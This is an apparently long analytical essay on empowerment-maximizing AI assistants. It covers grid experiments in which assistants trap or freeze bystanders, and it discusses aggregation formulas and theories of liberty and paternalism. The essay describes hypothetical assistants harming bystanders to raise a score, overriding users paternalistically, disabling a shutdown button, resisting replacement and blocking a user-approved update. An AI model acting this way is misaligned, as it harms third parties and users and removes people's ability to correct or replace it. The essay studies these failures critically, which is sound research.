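An assistant that raises one person's empowerment can lower someone else's, because people share space and objects. Suppose a box blocks the person's door, and the only free spot for it is in a corridor that a bystander uses. If the assistant moves the box there, the person can get out but the bystander is shut in, and the assistant's score includes only the person's gain.

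The bystander can also be an obstacle. Suppose she can stay in the hall or go to the kitchen, and he stands in the kitchen doorway half the time. If she has to choose before she sees whether he is there, her empowerment is 0.32 bits, the same as with a door that sticks half the time. Locking him in his bedroom raises it to 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes the general pattern, treating each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state and everyone else's actions as noise that makes the signal harder to read. An assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment therefore has a reason to keep the people around her still.

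### Measuring a bystander's loss

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this harm in small simulated grids. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, defines an assistant as disempowering a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time with that assistant than with one that acts at random.

Using a randomly acting robot as the baseline can hide a loss. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits of empowerment with no robot, 1.5 bits with a random one and 1.6 bits with the trained one. By this definition the trained robot hasn't disempowered him, although he had more empowerment before it arrived. The baseline can also count a robot as disempowering when it has made him no worse off. A random robot sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained robot that leaves him trapped counts as disempowering him, even though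 he would also be trapped with no robot.

The revised version also contains a theorem about when this happens. It defines a local trade-off as an action that raises the person's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with something else the assistant could have done. Closing a passage is an example if it also raises the person's empowerment. Suppose each local trade-off lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and the trained assistant makes four more of them than the random one, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does differently gains him at most 1.5 bits, he ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off than with the random assistant.

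The theorem that a person loses overall if his losses exceed his gains is almost true by definition. It doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose actions that cause such a loss, so Yang and colleagues had to run experiments to find out.

### What happened in the grids

In these grids, two simulated people walk by the shortest path to their goals, and neither gains from the other's failure. If they want the same square, both can stand on it at once. They can't walk through each other or move boxes. Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four sets of powers. In two settings it has a body. In one of these it can push and pull the boxes next to it, and in the other it can only push them. In the remaining two settings it has no body and can move any box, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

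The researchers generated 400 layouts and compared assistants that maximized the person's empowerment with assistants that inferred her goal. The figures below are the shares of layouts in which each type of assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's powers | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body (two settings) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
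| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did worse in every setting, so these results don't favour it as a way to protect bystanders. Mistaken guesses about the person's goal are unlikely to be the reason because, according to the paper's appendix, an assistant that maximizes her chance of reaching her goal can observe that goal.

The large gap in the last row may come from how far ahead each assistant looks. The empowerment score covers only where the person could be in three steps, so a bystander on the other side of the grid hardly affects it. An assistant that is helping the person reach a specific destination gains from keeping the bystander out of the way anywhere along her route. Once her path is clear, it may also freeze him because no other action is more useful.

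The assistants harmed bystanders by blocking or narrowing a passage, leaving them trapped, or freezing them. In one hand-designed grid, the assistant freed the person it was helping by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the person just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it did neither because neither would have raised its score. When Yang and colleagues took away its ability to pull, it helped the person less and harmed the bystander about as much.

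In another hand-designed grid, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more often during training. It received no direct reward for freezing, but learned to do it because it increased the empowerment of the person it was assisting.

The bystander also lost out in all four hand-designed grids when the assistant instead maximized Du and colleagues' variance proxy or either of two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

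The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a home or a hospital. The grids measured only five squares by five, and the program that generated them always boxed the person in at the start. It also kept the other boxes off the bystander's path and discarded any layout in which he couldn't reach his goal. This gave the person a lot to gain and the bystander something to lose. Yang and colleagues say that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. Real buildings have many such bottlenecks, but most people in them don't start out boxed in.

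### Adding the bystander to the score

An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues credit this joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which used empowerment to help agents coordinate.

The experiment used 110 versions of the grid with the blocked hallway, each with the key and the goals in different places. An assistant that maximized only the person's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The other four all had a goal in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. In those 106 layouts, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the rest. With the joint assistant, the bystander reached his goal more often, but the person reached hers less often than with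 the assistant that served her alone.

The joint objective worked better for bystanders than Yang and colleagues had expected. They see the loss to the assisted person as a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to help her, though they add that accepting it might fit society's values better. In the one layout they illustrate, both people still did much better than with a random assistant, so she lost only part of the benefit.

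Some people would accept that tradeoff. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier. Patients would soon stop using a robot that kept trapping their caregiver in the hallway.

However, an assistant that maximizes a plain sum of people's empowerment can still harm one person to benefit another. Suppose moving a box lets the person reach 16 places instead of 2 but leaves the bystander with 1 place instead of 4. She gains 3 bits of empowerment and he loses 2, so the joint assistant moves the box and traps him.

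### Protecting the people with the least power

Heitzig and Potham's objective is designed to prevent this. They combine everyone's individual power, the measure based on the goals each person can reach, into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I).

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the assistant penalizes inequality. We can call each term a person's shortfall. With ξ at 2, someone with 0 bits has a shortfall of 1, someone with 1 bit has 1/4 and someone with 2 bits has 1/16. More power always shrinks the shortfall, but each added bit shrinks it by less than the one before.

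In the case of the box, the assistant leaves it where it is, because the two shortfalls now add up to 0.31 (1/4 for her and 1/16 for him) and would add up to just over 1 if the assistant moved it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives this formula from a list of conditions. Only the distribution of power should matter, not who has it. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the aggregate, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up with more power than the other. Adding someone with unlimited power should leave the aggregate unchanged, so that one very powerful person can't make up for the weakness of others.

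The paper then proves a corollary about a person's last bit of power, a choice between two options. If she and k other people have 1 bit each, and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others can make up for reducing her to 0 bits.

When ξ is 2, three is the largest number of other people whose gains can never offset one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. Four people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 4 × 1/4 = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, her shortfall alone is 1. However powerful the other three become, their shortfalls stay above 0, so the total exceeds 1 and the aggregate falls.

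The protection fails once a fourth other person is added. The five shortfalls initially total 1.25. If the four others each rise above 2 bits, their combined shortfall drops below 0.25 and the total falls below 1.25. The assistant would then take away her only choice to give each of the four others five options instead of two.

The others' starting point matters too. If they already have 2 bits each, they have less to gain, so it takes more than 12 of them to outweigh her loss. But raising one person from 0 to 2 bits is enough, because it removes 15/16 of a shortfall, while her fall from 1 bit to 0 adds only 3/4 of one.

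Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ to 1, which protects her last bit against only one other person who also has 1 bit. A designer could raise ξ to protect it against more people, and a value of 10 would protect it against 1,023. At 10, though, the assistant gives almost no weight to anyone except the worst off. Raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 would outweigh doubling the options of 500 people who have four each.

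Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which they take from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. But a right in the usual sense would still hold even if a fourth person stood to gain from overriding it.

An assistant with a strong aversion to inequality can still give people unequal shares. Suppose two people with no power each need a wheelchair, and there is money for only one. Splitting the money would leave both without a wheelchair, so the assistant buys one. The formula scores giving it to either person equally.

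### Whose assistant it is

The formula treats everyone's power the same way, so an assistant that maximizes it gives no priority to the person who bought it. Suppose its owner has 3 bits of power and her neighbour has 1. With ξ at 2, raising the neighbour to 1.1 bits reduces the total shortfall by nearly three times as much as raising the owner to 4 bits, so the assistant would spend its time helping the neighbour instead of its owner.

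This may be right for a public service, but few people would pay for such a robot at home. An appendix to *A Fair Objective* suggests a compromise in which the assistant helps whoever it currently serves but avoids actions that it expects to lower everyone's aggregate long-term power. Because the limit applies to the aggregate, the assistant could still harm one bystander if it helped enough others.

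Someone also has to choose the weights. The plain sum weights the person and the bystander equally, but a designer could count the bystander's bits at half or a tenth of the person's. The buyer and the manufacturer both have reasons to prefer a low weight for the bystander, who usually isn't there when they choose it. A regulator could require a minimum weight, as building codes do for the width of corridors.

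An assistant that formally weights everyone equally may also treat them unequally in practice. As in the hospital case, a designer can inflate one person's calculated power by splitting her goals into finer ones. Splitting each goal into four adds 2 bits, and with ξ at 2 the assistant then gives her losses a sixteenth of their previous weight. Overestimating how reliably she makes decisions has a similar effect. The assistant gives the least protection to the people who seem most capable in its model, whether or not the model is right.

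The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do. A delivery robot that waits on a dropped kerb is a small nuisance to most pedestrians, but it may block a wheelchair user's only way off the road. A score calculated as if everyone could step over the kerb would show almost no loss. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know this about every bystander when there are many.

### Who is on the list

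The sum runs over a list of people, and anyone not on the list has no weight. Heitzig and Potham expect problems over who counts as human and over population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about changes in who exists and how many people there are. They leave these problems open, but some are easy to see from their formula.

Each person on the list adds a shortfall, which lowers the score. Two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate of 1 bit when ξ is 2. If they have a child who also has 1 bit, the aggregate falls to 0.42, even though nobody has lost anything. An assistant that added children to the list at birth would have a reason to discourage people from having them. If the list instead included possible future children from the start, with 0 bits each, the assistant would have a reason to encourage every birth.

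Deaths raise a more serious problem. *A Fair Objective* treats the list of people as fixed, so someone who dies stays on it with little or no power, and the assistant tries to prevent deaths. But a designer might reasonably count only the living. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and a fifth, who is bedridden, has 0. Her death would then raise the aggregate from −1 bit to 0 by removing a shortfall of 1.

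## Positive liberty, negative liberty and the risk of paternalism

Heitzig and Potham say their assistant protects people's power. Calling this power freedom would be contentious, because philosophers disagree about whether freedom is a kind of power, and some who thought so used the idea to justify coercion.

Berlin (1969) separates two questions about freedom in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in 1958. Negative liberty concerns how much a person can do without interference from other people. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls her choices, and she has it to the extent that she is her own master. A tolerant dictator may allow his subjects a great deal of negative liberty but no say in how he rules them.

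### A locked door and a broken leg

Only obstacles that other people create reduce negative liberty. In Berlin's examples, someone who can't read because she is blind, or can't run because she is lame, lacks an ability but not a liberty. He thought poverty was harder to classify, because a poor person is unfree to buy bread only if other people's arrangements have kept her poor.

Empowerment doesn't capture this distinction. Suppose a house has four rooms, two of them upstairs, and we count only which room a person ends up in. If she can reach all four, she has 2 bits of empowerment. Her empowerment falls to 1 bit whether someone locks the upstairs rooms or she breaks her leg and can't climb the stairs.

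This is useful in an assistant, because it can help a person with a broken leg get upstairs without first deciding whether anyone is to blame. But an assistant with this objective may also interfere with her in order to help her. Suppose it could pay for a stairlift by renting one of her ground-floor rooms to a lodger, who would keep it locked. She could then reach three rooms instead of two, so her empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 1.58, and the assistant would have a reason to do this without asking her. She might well have agreed, but Berlin would still say that she had lost some liberty. He thought that a gain in something else could make up for such a loss without being a gain in liberty.

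The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green would have called the stairlift a gain in freedom. In his 1881 lecture *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, he described true freedom as "the maximum of power for all" members of society to make the best of themselves, by which he meant a power to do things worth doing, in common with others. He used this idea to defend laws that limited the contracts people could make. A worker who agrees to work in an unventilated factory may ruin his health, and Green thought that a child without basic schooling is as crippled as if she had lost a limb. He therefore believed that factory regulations and compulsory education increased freedom, even though they interfered with employers, workers and parents.

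Empowerment is close to Green's idea of freedom, except that it doesn't require the things people can do to be worth doing. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate measure is closer still, because it covers everyone and gives the most weight to the people with the least power. Dropping Green's requirement keeps the designer's opinions about a good life out of the score, but it also means an assistant might clear three storeroom doors and leave the hospital door blocked.

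In 1967, the philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued that Berlin had split a single concept in two. According to MacCallum, every claim about freedom is about someone being free from some obstacle to do or become something. In his view, people who seem to have different concepts of freedom disagree about who is free, from what, and to do or become what. The table applies his scheme to the views discussed here.

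| | Who is free | From what | To do or become what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin's negative liberty | The person as she is | Interference by other people | Anything she could otherwise do |
| Green's freedom | Every member of society | Anything that stops people from making the best of themselves | Things worth doing |
| Empowerment | Someone who makes the best possible use of her actions | Anything that weakens the link between her actions and the results | Any outcome the designer counts as different |
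| Individual power | The person as the assistant predicts she would act | Anything that makes her less likely to reach a goal, including her own mistakes | Any goal on the designer's list |

MacCallum's scheme makes it harder to present empowerment as neutral, because the designer has to fill in all three places. Berlin rejected the scheme, arguing that a man struggling against his chains may want only to be rid of them. Suppose a person wears a chain long enough to reach every room in the house. If the score counts only which room she is in, removing the chain doesn't raise the score, so the assistant has no reason to remove it.

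### From being one's own master to having one

Berlin thought that positive liberty was a valid ideal but that it could lead to a dangerous argument. The argument starts from the idea that being free means being one's own master. Suppose a woman drinks every evening. She seems divided, because she wants a drink and also wishes she didn't. On this argument, the part of her that reasons is her "real self", and the craving enslaves it. Someone then claims to know what her real self wants, perhaps better than she does, and takes away the bottle.

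The man might admit that he is coercing her for her own good. Berlin accepted that such coercion could sometimes benefit her. He objected to the last step, in which the man denies that he is coercing her at all. The man says that her real self wanted to be sober, so he has only helped her do what she really wanted, and she is freer than before. Berlin thought that political movements had reasoned this way about whole populations, sometimes identifying people's real selves with a nation, a class or a state.

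In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner traces Berlin's language about the real self to the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who he says was influenced by Green. But Green himself objected to paternal government. In a passage that appears in Religion & Liberty Online's *Positive Freedom and Paternal Government*, he says that morality consists of duties people impose on themselves. A government can maintain the conditions in which people can act morally, but it can't force them to be good.

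An assistant that assumes nothing about a person's ends can't follow the argument Berlin described, because it never claims to know what her real self wants. An assistant that infers her goals is more at risk of doing so, because if it expects people to make mistakes, it can always dismiss a choice it disagrees with as a mistake.

A shorter argument for the same conclusion doesn't mention a real self. If freedom is the power to do things, and drinking reduces what the woman can do the next day, then taking away the bottle makes her freer. Suppose she could do any of eight things on the day after a sober evening, but only two on the day after drinking. Without the bottle, she loses 1 bit in the evening, the choice of whether to drink, but gains 2 bits the next day if she would have drunk. An assistant that maximizes the total would therefore take the bottle away if she drinks on more than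 half of her evenings, whether she regrets her drinking or enjoys it.

Capacity was supposed to be a means to whatever she wanted, but here the assistant imposes it on her as an end. This end is less intrusive than salvation or the classless society, because she can use her sober days however she likes. But an assistant that maximizes capacity can still demand a great deal from her, as it does from the traveller who scores highest if she never leaves home. A concern for people's capacities can also readily extend to their habits, as it did for Green, who campaigned against drink, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* (2003).

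Consent is one way to block this second route. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing, but warns that such systems could become paternalistic. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A woman who asks her assistant to hide the bottle has consented to guidance. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would hide it without being asked, and would have the same reason to keep it hidden after she asked for it back.

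### Protecting the power to choose

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which is meant to account for both the broken leg and the danger of coercion. They judge people's situations by what they are really able to do and be. Counting possessions isn't enough, because a bicycle is of little use to someone who can't ride it or who lives where there are no roads. Looking at what people actually do can also mislead, since someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, even though only the person fasting could choose to eat. A government that protects capabilities makes sure both can get food, without forcing either to eat it.

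Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum proposed ten, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, play and control over one's environment. She thinks everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each.

An assistant that aims to secure a minimum level of capability has much less reason to interfere than one that aims for the maximum. Once a person can look after her health, the assistant has no reason to stop her from doing something unhealthy just because her capabilities could be greater. The difficult cases are those where using a capability destroys it. If the woman who drinks becomes addicted, it may be unclear whether she is still choosing to drink or has lost the ability to choose. Nussbaum also allows governments to require some activities of children, such as going to school, because their capabilities as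 adults depend on them.

### A formal model of assistance

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the capability approach into a mathematical model of what it means for an AI system to help someone. What a person can do and be depends on her resources, her physical and mental characteristics, the society she lives in and how she uses what she has. For example, an older woman can read library books only if she can see well enough, has learned to read, can get to a library and lives in a society that lets her use it.

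A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all lives open to her. Her real freedom, Q*, is the subset of Q in which she stays above the minimum for every basic capability.

The model also includes her considered values, written v, which can rate a life on several scales without combining them into one number. Suppose she cares about her career and her family, and can choose among three lives. The first scores 5 for career and 1 for family, the second scores 1 and 5, and the third scores 1 on both. She has a reason to choose either of the first two, but not the third, because another life is at least as good on both scales and better on one. London and Heidari call the lives that no alternative beats in this way her maximal life plans.

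They then give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. It must leave her at least one life above the minimum, and for each of her maximal life plans, it must leave her some option at least as good by her own values.

These conditions handle some of the cases that are problems for empowerment. Suppose an assistant blocks a patient's way into the hospital in order to open three storerooms to her. Her empowerment rises, but the assistant has violated the second condition, because she has lost the option that mattered to her plans. If it had opened the storerooms and left the hospital door alone, London and Heidari would call the benefit weak at most. The conditions also forbid an assistant to keep the traveller at home if going away was one of her maximal life plans. They restrict what others may do to a person's options, but she remains free to make choices that use those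 options up.

London and Heidari accept some paternalism. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags him off. They think this is justified if four things are true:

- The friend knows what he would choose if he were well informed.
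- He is missing a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- Dragging him off does not burden him more than the mistake would.

The friend would go too far if he injured him or stopped the whole train from leaving.

If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. Suppose a man installs a monitoring system in his mother's home because he cares about her safety, but she cares more about her privacy. He is acting on his idea of her good rather than hers. London and Heidari use similar cases to explain several related wrongs. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the system, he is coercing her, because he restricts her options by threatening to leave her worse off. If he hides how much the system records, he is deceiving her, because he steers her choice by controlling what she knows. If he does either to sell the recordings, he is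 also exploiting her for material gain.

They define domination more broadly. One person dominates another if he has enough power over her information or circumstances to make her choose what he wants, whatever her own values are. Unjustified paternalism and exploitation are both forms of domination.

By these standards, an assistant that hides the bottle from a woman who knows the effects of drinking and has decided to drink anyway is being unjustifiably paternalistic, which an empowerment score doesn't capture. But the model's verdict depends on what she values, and it distinguishes her considered values from her passing desires. If she makes an important choice based on a desire that conflicts with those values, London and Heidari call this a breakdown in her agency. This is close to the division between a real self and a lower self that worried Berlin. Their four conditions make the distinction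 much harder to abuse, since anyone who could have told her the facts instead isn't justified in overruling her. London and Heidari also warn that others will often be wrong about what she values.

The model also fails to rule out closing off a person's options. Suppose an assistant finds the woman a new life that scores 5 for career and 5 for family, and then closes off every other option. This meets both of the model's conditions. It also meets London and Heidari's definition of assistance, because the new life is better than either of her old plans. Berlin, explaining John Stuart Mill's view, wrote that it wrongs a man to "block before him every door but one", however good the prospect behind it. Under London and Heidari's separate test for paternalism, the same act would also count as unjustified paternalism if the assistant could have told her about the new life and let her choose.

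London and Heidari say they want to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary and don't currently intend anyone to automate their criteria. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* explains that automating them would be hard because a machine would need a deep understanding of what people's activities mean to them, and someone would have to compile the list of basic capabilities. Heitzig and Potham took the idea of capability from the same tradition but avoided both tasks by counting any condition that a person might want to bring about.

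### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to theories of freedom concerned only with interference. He describes a slave who seems to have plenty of negative liberty because her kind master lets her do whatever she likes. Pettit thinks she is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and she has no control over whether he does. She may have to watch his moods and stay on good terms with him.

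She would count as powerful under Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on a person's chance of reaching each goal given what the assistant will actually do. Suppose her only possible goals are to enter each of four rooms, and the assistant holds the keys but always opens whichever room she asks for. Ignoring delays, she has 2 bits of power, the same as if she held the keys herself. If the assistant refuses one request in a hundred at random, she has 1.97 bits, the same as if she held the keys and the locks jammed one time in a hundred.

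In a 2011 article, Pettit tried to show that Berlin should have agreed with him. Berlin had denied that a prisoner can become free by losing the desire to leave. Pettit argued that if so, the prisoner can't become free by charming the jailer either, since in both cases the jailer still decides whether the door opens. The individual power score correctly doesn't rise when the prisoner loses the desire to leave, because it counts goals that the prisoner doesn't have. But it wrongly rises when the prisoner charms the jailer, because the jailer then opens the door more often.

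Ian Carter and the philosopher Matthew Kramer have defended the negative view against Pettit. They point out that a master's power usually does remove some options. If the slave can go where she likes only while she is polite to him, she can't both go out and insult him. A score that counted this combination as an outcome would fall. This reply is good when the master is easily offended, but not when he would put up with anything. Defenders of the negative view can say that in this case she is free, though only while he remains so tolerant.

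There are practical reasons to side with Pettit when it comes to AI systems. The score relies on a prediction of what the assistant will do, and a software update, a fault or a new owner could suddenly make that prediction wrong. The company that controls the assistant may also have power over everyone who depends on it.

Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might become more powerful than the people it helps. For example, if it does scientific research and reports the results, it may be the only one that can understand and use some of them. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem, provided that people's power grows too. On Pettit's view it could be a serious problem, because people would have more options but less ability to resist if the assistant turned against them.

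London and Heidari's conditions don't fully deal with the kind master either. Their definition of domination refers to the power to steer a person's choices, but their two conditions compare that person's options before and after someone acts. If the master already had his power and has never used it, he has done nothing that the conditions could forbid.

### Whether commitments are enough

Heitzig and Potham's assistant can make binding commitments, which seems to answer Pettit. In their model, a commitment removes actions from the set the assistant can choose from. If it commits to opening any door on request, it can no longer refuse. This is better than a kind disposition because it takes away the assistant's power to interfere.

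However, the assistant decides what to commit to. In Heitzig and Potham's theorem, it commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, which may include interference. If the assistant would have disabled the button that destroys it, committing to its policy makes the button permanently useless. A master who publishes his rules and can't break them is more predictable, but his slave still lives under rules the master chose.

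The assistant also has little reason to give up powers it doesn't expect to use. If the person already trusts it to open the doors, she has 2 bits whether it commits to opening them, gives her the keys or does neither, so it would gain nothing by making her less dependent on its goodwill.

A designer could change this by making the assistant assume that it might fail or become corrupted, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. If it assumed a 1% chance that it would refuse to open any door, giving her the keys would raise her present power by 0.03 bits. With a 10% chance, the gain would be 0.30 bits. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score would give more weight to a permanent failure. Assuming it might fail gives the assistant a reason to hand over the keys. But if the assumed risk is small, the reason is weak, and the assistant would keep the keys if that let it help her slightly more in some other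 way.

In the mathematics, a commitment is binding because the actions that the assistant has ruled out are no longer available. A real assistant might be able to change its own software or persuade someone to release it, and its maker might be able to release it too. A commitment that any of them could undo isn't binding. Giving her the keys is safer, provided that the assistant can't get them back.

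Pettit cares most about whether people control the power they are subject to. An assistant would come closer to his standard if the person could set and revise the terms of its commitments, and if someone independent of both the assistant and its maker enforced those terms. She would also need to be able to replace the assistant. An assistant that maximized her power might resist this arrangement for the same reason it might disable its destroy button, so its designers would have to impose the arrangement as a separate constraint.

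## Promoting autonomy and respecting it

Philosophers distinguish between promoting a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, and honouring it, which means complying with it in one's own conduct even if this leaves less of it in the world. If designers forbid an assistant to resist being replaced, regardless of how this affects its score, they are no longer treating the person's power only as something to increase.

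In *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*, Pettit (2001) describes a state facing a fascist group that is likely to stir up hatred and thereby drastically reduce minorities' freedom of speech. A state that promotes free speech silences the group so that more people can speak, while a state that honours free speech lets the group talk.

Pettit takes the distinction from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought that rights are side constraints, which forbid an agent to violate a right even when one violation would prevent several others. He described the alternative, minimizing the total number of violations, as "something like a utilitarianism about rights". A side constraint need not be absolute. Nozick left open whether someone could breach one to avert a catastrophe, and Pettit adds that few rights outweigh everything else. But nobody may breach a right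 just to increase respect for that same right.

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment promotes autonomy. Its score depends on how much influence the person ends up with, so a loss of influence that the assistant causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent.

### The daughter and the broccoli

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines parents who keep urging their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. She could object that she would be better off choosing her own food, but this objection fails if they can show that she would be better off with the pressure and the vegetables. She could instead tell them to stop because the decision is hers. This reason comes from her authority over her own life, so it holds even if they are right about her diet. Darwall thinks respect means recognizing that authority. If her parents ignore it, she can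 hold them to account, and they may owe her an apology.

A small child doesn't yet have this authority. Her parents may give her protest little weight in itself and consider only what is good for her.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment can take account of the daughter's first answer but not her second. It might let her choose dinner because having the choice is worth something. But if good health would give her more options than choosing dinner does, her objection doesn't change the calculation. A designer could add points for doing as she asks, but a large enough gain elsewhere would still outweigh them.

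### One choice for two

An assistant that maximizes total empowerment would take the bottle from a woman who drinks every evening, because she would then have more choices the next day. An assistant that respects her autonomy might warn her about the next day, but it would leave the bottle alone unless she asked for it to be hidden.

Darwall uses a similar test involving several people. Suppose that if you interfered with A's choice, seeing it would shock B into not interfering with C in the same way. There is one interference either way, so a person who only wants to minimize interference has no reason to leave A alone. If B were about to interfere with two people, the minimizer would have to interfere with A. A duty to respect autonomy requires each agent not to interfere, so it gives you a reason to leave A alone in both cases.

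Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality doesn't prevent this trade. Suppose three people have 1 bit of power each, and two of them will fall to 0 unless the assistant takes the third person's bit instead. With their inequality parameter, ξ, set to 2, the total shortfall is 2.25 if the assistant does nothing (1 + 1 + 1/4) and 1.5 if it interferes (1 + 1/4 + 1/4). It therefore interferes, as it would at any positive ξ. Their guarantee about a person's last bit doesn't help the third person, because it protects people from being sacrificed for others' gains, and here the assistant is preventing others' losses.

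Pettit calls such situations "perverse" when they involve private individuals, who rarely face them, but he thinks a state could face them much more often. An assistant that ran in millions of homes and could forecast people's behavior might be closer to the state's position.

### Whether a maximizer can leave people alone

Consequentialists, who think the right act is the one that best promotes what is good, can reply that a maximizer needn't calculate each time it acts. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) argues that people should make decisions on some other basis if doing so does more good. It cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who said that no sound utilitarian expected a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in mind. Likewise, an assistant might empower people most by following a strict rule never to override them, since its forecasts will sometimes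 be wrong and people can plan better around an assistant they trust.

Whether the rule scores best depends on how accurate the assistant's forecasts are. Suppose the assistant finds 100 occasions on which an override seems worthwhile. Each correct override gains 1 bit and each mistaken one loses 2. If the assistant is right 60 times, overriding loses 20 bits overall, so the rule does better. If it is right 90 times, overriding gains 70 bits, so the rule does worse. On this argument, people lose the rule's protection as the assistant becomes more capable.

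Pettit himself pointed out in 2001 that this kind of defence gives up constraints at the deepest level. If a state should respect rights because officials would abuse the power to breach them, or because citizens then feel secure, the reason for the constraint is its good results. In *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books), the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that people can make more or less plausible arguments of this kind for strict legal protections. But he thinks our immediate sense of what may not be done to a person comes before any calculation of costs and benefits.

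Another reply is to count respect itself among the good results, as Pettit does when he includes the respect people give others by acting from a respectful attitude. His 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, which Andrić (2019) criticizes in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, develops the idea that goods like respect depend partly on what a person would do in different circumstances. On this view, an assistant that would override someone whenever doing so would produce a better total doesn't respect her even when it leaves her alone. A maximizer that valued respect would then have a much better reason to be reliable. But empowerment scores don't include this good, and a maximizer that did include it could still fail to respect one person if that led others to respect two.

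Pettit also argues that honouring respect amounts to promoting one's own "delivery of respect". This formulation could be dangerous if applied to an assistant that plans ahead. Suppose a software update due tomorrow will make the assistant override its user twice, and she has told it to accept the update. An assistant that maximized its own record of respect would block the update tonight, because that would override her only once. A side constraint that applied to each decision would forbid blocking it. Penalizing the assistant for every override would therefore not be enough to make it honour her choices. The designer would have to exclude overrides from the actions it can choose.

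Consequentialists can also complain that someone who never promotes autonomy neglects people with few options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and can't get out. A passer-by who leaves him there hasn't interfered with him, but has done nothing for his autonomy either. This is a good objection to an assistant that only follows constraints. But respect for autonomy may require more than leaving people alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* argues that such respect involves duties to support autonomy as well as duties not to interfere. An assistant could work hard to get the man out of the pit and still refuse to override anyone to do so.

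### What autonomy requires

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to plan and to choose among them, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

The man in the pit fails the first condition. In Raz's story he can decide only whether to eat now or later, sleep now or later, and scratch his left ear or not. If the designer counts all three choices, the man can produce eight outcomes and has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as the traveller with a ticket to any of eight destinations.

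Having more options isn't always better for autonomy either. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that some options entice people away from the lives they want. Suppose a person can spend her evening on any of eight activities and always does the one she intends. She has 3 bits of empowerment and 3 bits of individual power. Then the assistant installs a gambling app, and half the time she ends up gambling, whatever she meant to do. Her empowerment rises to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If we use Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent of 2 and ignore delays, her individual power falls to log₂(8 × 0.5² + 1), or 1.58 bits. Individual power therefore covers part of Raz's second condition, because it measures how reliably she carries out an aim, but it doesn't measure how well she forms one.

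Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when used to pursue what is good. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this claim is too strong. An assistant that followed Raz would need a theory of the good life, which defenders of empowerment hope to avoid.

A threat can violate the third condition without changing the number of outcomes a person can choose between. Suppose a voter has the deciding vote between two candidates, and one of them threatens to cut down a tree on his own land that shades her garden unless she votes for him. Before the threat, she could elect either candidate and the tree would stand. Afterwards, she can elect him and keep the tree, or elect his rival and lose it. She has two possible outcomes in both cases, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. If each outcome counts as a possible goal, her individual power is also unchanged.

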